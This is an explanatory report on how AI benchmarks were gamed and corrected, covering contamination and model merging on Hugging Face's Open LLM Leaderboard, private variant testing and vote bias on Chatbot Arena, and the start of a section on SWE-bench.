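Fourrier also explains why it mattered to test models under identical conditions. Her team tried several layouts for the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, for example leaving out the word "question" or putting the answer letters in brackets, and scores varied by as much as 30 points out of 100. Using the same software for every model also means that one mistake in it can affect every model's score. The team briefly included a test called DROP but removed it because the software treated a full stop as the end of an answer and cut off decimals.

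### Two tests that decided the ranking

The first version of the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests. Many entries descended from Mistral-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. In *Brainstorming*, a discussion on the leaderboard's pages, a user listed how much the best fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B (one trained further on a smaller dataset) had gained over the original on each test.

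| Test | What it contains | Best gain over Mistral-7B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods | 30.6 |
| ARC | School science questions | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 5.1 |
| Winogrande | Working out which noun a sentence refers to | 4.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge questions from 57 subjects | 1.1 |

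Each test counted for a sixth of the average, so the largest gain on GSM8K raised the average by 5.9 points and the largest gain on MMLU by only 0.2. Improving on GSM8K and TruthfulQA was therefore the quickest way to move up the ranking.

Some of that improvement was probably real, since a model can get better at word problems with practice. But Hugging Face later confirmed that both tests had entered some of the datasets developers used for fine-tuning. A model could then score well on TruthfulQA, which researchers also use as a safety measure, because it had seen the questions rather than because it avoided falsehoods.

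Users disagreed about what counts as contamination. Several accepted training on maths problems in general but objected to training on test questions with the numbers changed. A Hugging Face employee pointed out that a contaminated model isn't necessarily bad. Another user replied that it still gets undeserved credit, and that honest developers then have to either cheat to keep up or stop caring about the ranking.

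### How model merging works

Merging spread these gains to other models. Developers build a merged model by combining the weights (parameters) or layers of existing models, usually without further training. They only need to download the models and run a script.

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in another, the merged model gets 0.32. The average can also be uneven, such as 70% of one model and 30% of the other. This works for two fine-tuned versions of the same original because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the weight in a given position still has much the same function in both. Weights in the same position don't have matching functions in two models trained separately from scratch, so a plain average of those models is normally useless.

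Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, corrects a side effect of averaging. Think of all the weights in one part of a model as the coordinates of an arrow. The average of two equally long arrows that point in different directions is shorter than either of them. SLERP moves along the arc between the two arrows and keeps the length. For arrows a and b with an angle Ω between them, and a share t for the second model, the formula is

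slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] b

If the arrows are at right angles and have length 1, the plain average has length 0.71 and the SLERP result has length 1. At 10 degrees, which is more like the angle between two closely related models, the plain average is only 0.4% too short. The choice of method then matters little, and any large gain must come mainly from the models being merged.

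A third method combines the layers of two language models into a longer series for text to pass through. David Noel Ng describes an example in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng (2026)). In November 2023 a developer called Alpindale released Goliath-120b, which alternates blocks of about 16 layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The blocks overlap, so text passes through the first 16 layers of one model and then goes back to the ninth layer of the other. Each of the original models has 80 layers and Goliath has 137. No layer had received input from a later one during training, and Ng was surprised that Goliath worked at all.

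Many developers combined merging with preference tuning. In the usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. On the leaderboard this turned into a cycle:

1. Pick two high-ranking models of the same family and merge them.
2. Tune the merged model on preference data.
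3. Submit it to the leaderboard.
4. If it ranks high, somebody else picks it for the next merge.

Hugging Face found models near the top of the leaderboard that had gone through more than 20 steps of merging and fine-tuning. This cycle resembles the attack that Blum and Hardt described, in which a contestant keeps the submissions that scored well on public questions and combines them by majority vote. Merging combines models differently, but in both cases the public score determines which ones are combined.

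### A contaminated family

One disputed case concerns Marcoroni-7B-v3. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user called rishiraj traced its ancestry and suggested that it carried leaked test data. Another user then followed its descendants to two popular models by Maxime Labonne, whose teaching material on building language models many developers relied on. The links run as follows:

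| Model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| una-cybertron-7b-v2 | Shared a dataset with a later version that Hugging Face had flagged as contaminated |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | A merge that included a version of una-cybertron |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | Preference tuning of the model above |
| Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | A merge that included Marcoroni |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Labonne's merge, which included the model above |
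| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | A further version by the company Argilla |
| Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B | Labonne's models, built on Argilla's |

Hugging Face never officially flagged Marcoroni. Its maker had deleted it, and the maintainers usually didn't flag deleted models because these no longer appeared in the ranking. Models derived from it stayed in the ranking. Labonne wrote that he was embarrassed to have inadvertently spread contaminated models, asked for his own to be flagged, and started over from models he considered cleaner.

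The evidence of contamination is stronger for Turdus, because its maker acknowledged it. The user MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed merges built on Turdus and on a related model, Garrulus. One of them, NexoNimbus-7B, included Garrulus and was itself included in another model. Turdus's maker had defended it by saying that its scores on the five tests other than Winogrande were also 0.2% higher than its parent's, which suggests that the leak concerned Winogrande. At the time, every seven-billion-parameter model that ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Hugging Face's staff flagged all the models on MichaelKarpe's list.

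The makers of merged models may not have known this. According to a user in *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard*, some developers never read the discussion pages, merged the top-ranked models and got a higher score.

Merging a contaminated model in equal shares with a clean relative keeps about half of the change that the leaked data made to the weights, and a second merge with a clean model leaves about a quarter. But developers chose models by their scores, which leaked answers raise, so the other model in the merge was often contaminated too. If both descend from the same contaminated model, the leak may hardly weaken from one generation to the next. The users inferred contamination from a model's ancestry, which shows that leaked data could have reached the model but not how many points it added.

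fblgit, the developer of una-cybertron, argued in the Marcoroni discussion that flagging was the wrong response. He wrote that a few leaked maths questions could not explain a two-point rise on ARC, and that flagging every suspect model would remove the top 50 small models even though many had improved. His gains on ARC are evidence that leaked maths questions were not the whole explanation, but they are not evidence against leaks from other tests. He wanted Hugging Face to replace GSM8K and run the models again. Labonne thought the suspect models should be flagged, but agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad tests.

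### What the maintainers tried

Hugging Face's first remedy was to hide merged models by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* (gate369), a developer whose merges had often reached first place complained that this setting also hid flagged and deleted models, which made merging look like cheating. A maintainer replied that it was almost impossible to trace what data a merge of merges contained, especially when some of its ancestors no longer existed. She added that high scores often failed to carry over to actual use after a few rounds of merging and tuning.

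A hobbyist in the same discussion, for example, thought a fine-tuned Mistral-7B that scored 66.7 was about as good as merged models that scored around 76, and he found larger models that scored below 76 clearly better. Labonne had the opposite impression, that the merged models seemed better than the clean ones. Neither ran a controlled comparison.

Staff also worked on a tool to detect contamination, but they later put discussions of the problem on hold while they finished other software, according to a reply in TNTOutburst's *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*. They required developers to submit a description of each model and its licence, but found no good way to make them declare their training data or the models they had merged. Checking suspect models one by one took time from other work, and the maintainers depended on volunteers to report them. One volunteer said the site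 let new members post only once every 24 hours.

Labels for merged models remained unreliable after the leaderboard's relaunch. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, the developer fblgit reported that several of the top 50 entries were merges that their makers had submitted as ordinary models. The maintainers agreed that running a merging script differs from training a large model, and offered to flag the entries he named.

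### The harder second version

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the six tests, giving three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests were saturated. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Some tests also contained errors. MMLU had wrong answers, and the software for GSM8K cut replies off at a colon, which penalised models that wrote longer ones.

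The second version dropped GSM8K and TruthfulQA altogether. Its six tests were:

- **MMLU-Pro:** a harder version of MMLU, checked by experts, with ten possible answers instead of four.
- **GPQA:** science questions that people with a PhD in the subject find manageable and others find very hard.
- **MuSR:** puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries.
- **MATH, level 5:** the hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions.
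- **IFEval:** instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as including a certain keyword.
- **BBH:** 23 tasks in reasoning and language on which earlier models had not beaten people.

Cost limited which tests the leaderboard could use. Fourrier estimated that a machine for these tests rented for about $100 an hour at public prices. A model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours, or roughly $200, and one with 70 billion took about twenty hours, or roughly $2,000. Her team used whatever computing capacity Hugging Face's other research left idle, preferred multiple-choice tests because they are cheaper to run, and kept only the hardest part of MATH.

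The new tests were public too, though GPQA's makers required an account to keep web crawlers away from the questions. Fourrier also said that some institutions had asked her for the hidden answers to GAIA, a benchmark she had helped build, and that her team had refused.

Some models moved by as many as 50 places. Several models from the company 01.AI had scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon, and now did decently on MATH. Others had scored high on GSM8K and got almost nothing on MATH. Contamination could explain that, but so could chat tuning, since Hugging Face found that chat-tuned models sometimes did much worse at maths than the originals, apparently because they wrote too much. Large models from well-known companies filled most of the first new top ten. This is weak evidence about merged models, because the staff had started with a hand-picked list of widely used models.

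### Why normalising scores changes the order

Hugging Face also changed how it calculated the average. A model that guesses at random gets 50% on a two-choice test and usually nothing on a test where it must write the answer. Adding the raw scores together gives credit for guessing. The second version therefore rescaled each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. If s is the raw score and c the score expected from guessing, the normalised score is

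100 × (s − c) / (100 − c)

Suppose two models take one written test and one two-choice test:

| | Written test | Two-choice test, raw | Raw average | Two-choice test, normalised | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 55 | **37.5** | 10 | 15 |
| Model B | 12 | 62 | 37 | 24 | **18** |

Model A leads on the raw average and model B on the normalised one, because normalising adjusts for guessing. On a two-choice test, a model that could answer 10% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 55. B's 62 corresponds to being able to answer 24%.

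Normalising in effect changes the weights of the tests. One raw point counts double on a two-choice test, about 1.33 times on a four-choice test and 1.11 times on a ten-choice test. Normalising also makes some tests look harder. After normalisation, GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro as one of the two hardest tests by average score, because most models did little better than chance on GPQA.

The adjustment makes the comparison fairer but no more certain, because it magnifies differences due to chance as well as skill. If each test in the example had 1,000 questions and the models' errors were independent, B's three-point lead would be only about 1.3 standard errors, and a new set of questions could easily reverse it.

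### First place by repeating seven layers

Ng reached first place on the leaderboard's second version in mid-2024 without training or averaging any weights. He took a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer open model from Alibaba, and repeated seven of its layers. The modified model runs layers 0 to 51, then returns to layer 45 and continues to the end. The repeated layers increase its size from 72 to 78 billion parameters, and the added parameters are all copies.

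Ng had been wondering what the middle layers do. Models of that time could often answer a question written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and reply in the same code. He guessed that the early layers translate any input into an internal form, the middle layers do the reasoning, and the last layers translate the result back. Goliath suggested that a model could still work with its layers in a different order.

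To find out which layers to repeat, he tried every block of consecutive layers, of which an 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240. Running the leaderboard's own tests on all of them would have taken years on his two gaming graphics cards, so he used two quick tests. In the first, the model had to solve very hard arithmetic problems, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, without writing out any working, and it got partial credit for close answers. In the second, from a benchmark called EQ-Bench, the model read a description of a social situation and rated how strongly a person in it would feel certain emotions. He chose the block that gave the best combined score when repeated.

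His page for the model, published under the user name dnhkng, gives the model's leaderboard results and the percentage change from the parent model's score on each test. The parent's scores in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Test | Parent model | Seven layers repeated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH, level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
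| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| **Average** | **43.61** | **44.75** | **+1.14** |

The gain is small, and nearly all of it comes from MuSR and MATH. The reported 17.72% rise on MuSR is a relative increase, equal to 3.57 points. But Ng chose among thousands of variants by their results on two other tests, so his choice could not inflate the leaderboard score the way picking the highest-scoring of twenty equal models does. Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation, because he added no data and any leak in the parent model would have raised both models' scores.

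Other developers fine-tuned Ng's model further. *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1* (dfurman, 2024) described one such version, tuned on 1,500 examples of preference data, as the top model in October 2024. By early 2026, descendants of Ng's model held the top four places in the archived ranking, with averages between 50.77 and 52.08. Their lead is limited evidence for his method, because the first round of tuning on top of his model added about six points, five times as much as repeating the layers had. Testing whether the repeated layers contributed to that gain would require giving the 72-billion-parameter parent the same tuning and comparing the results. Ng came to believe that some competitors were training on the test questions.

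### When a merge is a finding

Ng thinks repeating a block of middle layers can help because these layers form circuits, groups that carry out one operation together, and repeating a whole group gives the model a second pass at a problem. As evidence, he notes that repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse, and that repeating some other blocks ruined it. One version generated text about wanting to act like a cowboy, followed by pages of laughter. These failures are somewhat like the controls that Diaz-Rodriguez asks for, since they show that extra layers don't help in general. They don't prove the circuit explanation, because a block might help for some other reason. Ng published two more posts on this work in March 2026, including one on whether the middle layers represent meaning independently of language.

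Academic researchers had been asking similar questions. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports experiments that skipped or repeated the middle layers of trained models without adjusting their parameters. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) copied only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Copying the first of these once or twice often improved performance considerably, with or without further training. Ng, by contrast, found that repeating the very first layers did harm. The results may be compatible, because Ng copied whole layers and worked with different models, but they make it unlikely that repetition helps only in the middle layers.

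This work counts as a finding because the researchers compared each altered model with its unaltered parent, knew exactly what had changed, and learned something about how language models work. Most merges on the leaderboard met none of these conditions. Their developers mixed models of unknown history, chose the mixture using the same tests that ranked it, and reported the rank. Some merges may still have been better than their parents. The leaderboard could not show this because its tests were public, but a comparison on questions written after all the models were trained could have.

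Merging is therefore no more suspect than fine-tuning, and SLERP or layer stacking could produce a result as informative as Ng's. But the leaderboard gave developers little reason to look for such a result. A higher average raised a model's rank equally whether it came from a better model or from leaked answers, and carefully comparing a merged model with its parents did nothing for its rank.

### Retirement

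Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025 after evaluating about 11,000 models over two years, according to Fourrier's website. On 14 March the user burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face and recommended other leaderboards that the community maintained. He thought it was more sustainable for many groups to share the work than for one company to test every language model.

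One developer replied angrily that the replacements mainly ranked models from large providers. The old site had tested anyone's model for free, and amateurs had often outranked companies there. The developer thought Hugging Face should simply have changed the tests every few months. Fourrier had expected to keep renewing them, and said in 2024 that a third set would follow when the second was no longer useful.

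Hugging Face has archived the results of both versions, and its evaluation page now offers a tool for finding a suitable leaderboard and instructions for building one. The company also maintains a guidebook on evaluation and LightEval, a program developers can use to test their own models, though they again have to persuade others to trust the results. Chatbot Arena was first on burtenshaw's list of replacements. It ranks models by people's votes, so it has no fixed questions to leak.

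## Chatbot Arena and private testing of model variants

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

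By 2025 Chatbot Arena had become one of the most influential rankings of language models. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*).

### How votes become a rating

A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for comparisons between pairs. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that, leaving ties aside, model i beats model j with probability

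P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard converts them to ratings on the scale that chess players use, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If model i leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and the probability is 1/1.56, or about 64%. Smaller leads mean much less:

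| Lead in points | Share of battles the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This only works if chains of battles connect all the models and the battles are a fair sample of each model's performance.

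Ratings are uncertain because votes are limited. Near a 50% win rate, a change of one percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points. A model's rating therefore has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and one of its models, Maverick, ranked second on the Arena. The entry was a separate version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned to produce answers people prefer and which the public could not use. Meta disclosed this in the small print, and the Arena had no explicit rule against it, according to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*.

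On 8 April, Chatbot Arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, announced that they would add the public version, and wrote that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Press reports that month put the public version in 32nd place. Both versions were variants of Maverick, so much of the gap probably came from tuning one of them to appeal to voters.

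Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, no single model had all the scores Meta advertised. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

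### Twenty-seven private variants

Companies could also enter unreleased models on the Arena under code names, and Meta had tested many before settling on one. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described how widespread this was. It combined several sources covering about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, with 243 models from 42 providers. The Arena's public data leave out private models, so the researchers also collected 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified unnamed models by asking each one who had made it.

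*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are estimates, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The period studied also covered the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta was probably testing more than usual. The paper's later conference abstract keeps the figure of 27 but no longer names the company.

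Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered five open-weight (downloadable) models of its own and so had an interest in the outcome. They disclose this connection in the paper and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of these models, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. However, the operators have the full records, and in their published reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they dispute several other numbers but not the figure of 27.

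Singh and colleagues alleged that the Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few favoured companies test many variants and publish only the best. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories entered more models because they developed more. It also said it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four private variants from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all entered for their study. LMArena's figure includes models that handle images, so both counts may be right.

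Although the Arena had published its policy on private testing, the Cohere researchers say they learned of the practice only when they contacted the organisers in November 2024. Whether the Arena actively favoured some companies remains in dispute.

### How much the best variant gains

If a company publishes the best of many variants, part of its lead comes from luck, because even among twenty equally good models, one will score highest by chance. Another part may come from real differences between the variants. The two sides disagree mainly because they measure different parts of the lead.

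LMArena calculated that luck adds about 11 points to the best score when 50 variants are tested with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. This is plausible, since the best of 50 equal models scores on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points if the standard error is about 6. With only 1,000 votes each, the gain would be about 25 points, so the bias is not negligible when a model first appears.

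Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants whose ratings varied around an average of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but also one of about 50 points from testing 20. These results are inconsistent, because the first would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The simulation therefore can't show how much a company gains on the real site by choosing its best variant.

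The researchers also ran a test on the Arena itself, submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied correctly that this difference was within the margin of error, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so noise alone was enough to move a model past four others. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

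LMArena argues that such a difference is a real improvement and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if readers want to know what voters prefer. But a company with 27 attempts has an advantage over one with a single attempt, much as uneven tuning favoured new methods over old ones in metric learning. Readers of the leaderboard cannot allow for this because they don't know how many attempts each company made.

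LMArena's first reply disappointed Willison. The operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, but a company can still pick its best-scoring variant and keep the other scores secret. He wanted a footnote giving the number of variants tested and all their scores.

### Who receives the data

Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts that Arena visitors submit. Each battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can record every prompt it receives. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Companies that did not run their own models had less access. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered the makers of unreleased models samples of up to 20% of the votes.

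Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received a combined 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. The Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 3.3% for one from Reka.

LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. Singh and colleagues wanted it to return to a method its own organisers had proposed, which gives more battles to the pairs of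 models whose results are most uncertain.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test, but some questions recur, so data from one month can reveal some of the questions models will get the next. In January 2025, 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models had received in December 2024 came up again word for word. Counting close paraphrases raises the figure to 9%.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

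| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's most quoted figure, a gain of 112%, is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* misreports it as meaning that Arena ratings can double. LMArena objected that the test used a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so it can't show what would happen on the Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that scores on the test, ArenaHard, have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. That correlation is less reassuring for a model trained on Arena data, because the training may raise its scores from the test's judge more than it improves its standing with voters.

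In the experiment, the models became far better at Arena questions but no better at MMLU. It is still unknown how much of this gain carries over to real votes. Singh and colleagues consider it likely that the large companies train on their Arena data, but they did not observe this.

### Models that disappeared

The Arena stops showing older models to voters, and Singh and colleagues found that it often did so without notice. By their count, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47 entries. The Arena had stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

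Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain, because visitors' questions change over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to just over half by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of removing models from the leaderboard, using four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Halfway through, most battles switched to the second kind. When the researchers removed one model at that point, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four stayed. The example is extreme, since real models rarely swap places so sharply, and the researchers did not measure how much removals had changed the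 real leaderboard. LMArena did not defend the silent removals, and it promised to mark retired models and explain its rules more clearly.

### How few votes it takes

The leading models are often so close that a small number of votes can change their order. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 battles and is five points behind the model ranked above it. Removing 43 of its defeats (1.4% of its battles) or adding 44 victories would close the gap.

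An organised group could add 44 victories to a model's record by voting for it whenever it appeared. If the model took part in 2% of battles, this would take about 2,200 battles, and the group would have to recognise the model without seeing its name. Singh and colleagues cite research by Huang and others (2025) showing that attackers can do this cheaply, and work by Zhao, Min and others suggesting that several voting strategies could raise a model's ranking. Singh and colleagues did not look for rigged votes, because the operators remove suspicious votes before publishing the data. They warn that the operators tell companies when testing begins and which code name their model has, which would make rigging easier.

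The Arena limits votes per IP address and uses software to block bots. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A filter like this should catch someone who always votes for one company's models, but it would have more trouble with a large group whose members each cast a few dishonest votes among many honest ones.

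### What voters like

Even honest voters may reward qualities that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Willison thought bulleted lists and answers of a certain length did better on the Arena, but he gave no measurements. He was also suspicious because his favourite model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked only 20th. That month it ranked first by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay for access to many models. The two rankings measure different things, since OpenRouter's users choose models for real work and consider price as well as quality. Willison noted that one large customer could change OpenRouter's ranking by switching models.

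The Arena's own corrections are better evidence that style matters. It offers a version of the ranking with "style control", which adds a term for features of the answer to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ + b·x)/400))

Here x measures how the two answers differ in a feature such as length, and the program estimates b from the votes together with the ratings. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time. That advantage is worth about 35 rating points, which a company could gain by training its model to write more. With style control, the term b·x accounts for the 35 points, so the model's rating stays the same. The correction can be too large if longer answers are sometimes better because they are more thorough.

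In May 2026 Arena applied the same approach to two other biases, both unrelated to answer quality. After it began inserting battles into ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

A correction accounts only for features that someone has measured. Voters may also prefer answers that agree with or flatter them, and recognising flattery is much harder for a program than counting words. This matters in the case of Llama 4, because a company that tunes a model on voters' preferences will reinforce whatever voters reward, including habits that no correction covers.

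The voters also differ from the general public. Singh and colleagues note that many are developers who like puzzles and maths problems. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site's limit of 12,000 characters also excludes long documents, so the votes are of little use to a company choosing a model to summarise contracts.

### The Arena in late 2026

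Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts some of the critics' proposals. Arena keeps a public list of retired models and has published the code that calculates the rankings. If it tested a model privately before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Under a rule that would have covered Llama 4, a company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model, and Arena removes the model if this turns out to be untrue.

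The Arena did not adopt the change that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent. Companies may still test any number of unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant, though nobody can stop a test of a model that is already public. New votes remove the luck from a chosen variant's score, but readers still don't learn how many other variants the company tried. The Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the companies.

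The Arena is now a business whose customers include the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI companies detailed analyses of how users judge their models, as a paid service. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, up from $30 million in January. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It says it has tens of millions of visitors a month, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

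The Arena could use this income to improve its evaluations, and customers would value its rankings less if people distrusted them. But the income also gives the Arena a reason not to impose rules its largest customers dislike, such as publishing every private score. There is no public evidence that payments have affected the rankings. Outsiders could use the open code and partial data to detect some kinds of favouritism, but not in private tests.

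Since June 2026, the Arena has also ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, using signs other than votes, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. These measures have also needed fixes. Until September, the score for responding to corrections counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit.

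## SWE-bench and the leaderboards for coding agents

Chatbot Arena needs voters because most conversations have no single right answer. Code is easier to grade, since a computer can run it and check the result. This helped make programming the main field in which companies compare AI agents. The benchmark they have cited most, SWE-bench, measures how often a model can fix bugs in real software.

### A bug report and hidden tests

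Jimenez and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 problems for *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They looked for accepted pull requests, which are code changes proposed by programmers, that dealt with a bug report, called an issue, and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests and confirmed that the tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

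The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It has to find the fault, which may involve several files, and submit a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the model has never seen. Some of them failed on the old code and should now pass. The rest passed on the old code and are run again to check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch gets no credit if it fails any of these tests.

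In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or 45 of them. Some of the failures occurred because tests rejected correct repairs, issues were too vague to have one solution, or tests were run on the wrong operating system. In August 2024 OpenAI therefore published a cleaned subset, SWE-bench Verified. It had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems, with three developers on each, and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company needed a reliable measure for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, the ability to do software engineering unaided counted as a sign of risky autonomy.

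SWE-bench Verified soon became the score that companies quoted at launches. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic placed it beside their other headline figures, that the trade press treated it as proof that a model was ready for business use, and that a survey of 100 chief information officers found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The tasks were narrower than this use implied. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, Brand and Denain (2025) called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but found that it consisted of simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

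### OpenAI withdraws its own benchmark

Progress on Verified then slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be flawed, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

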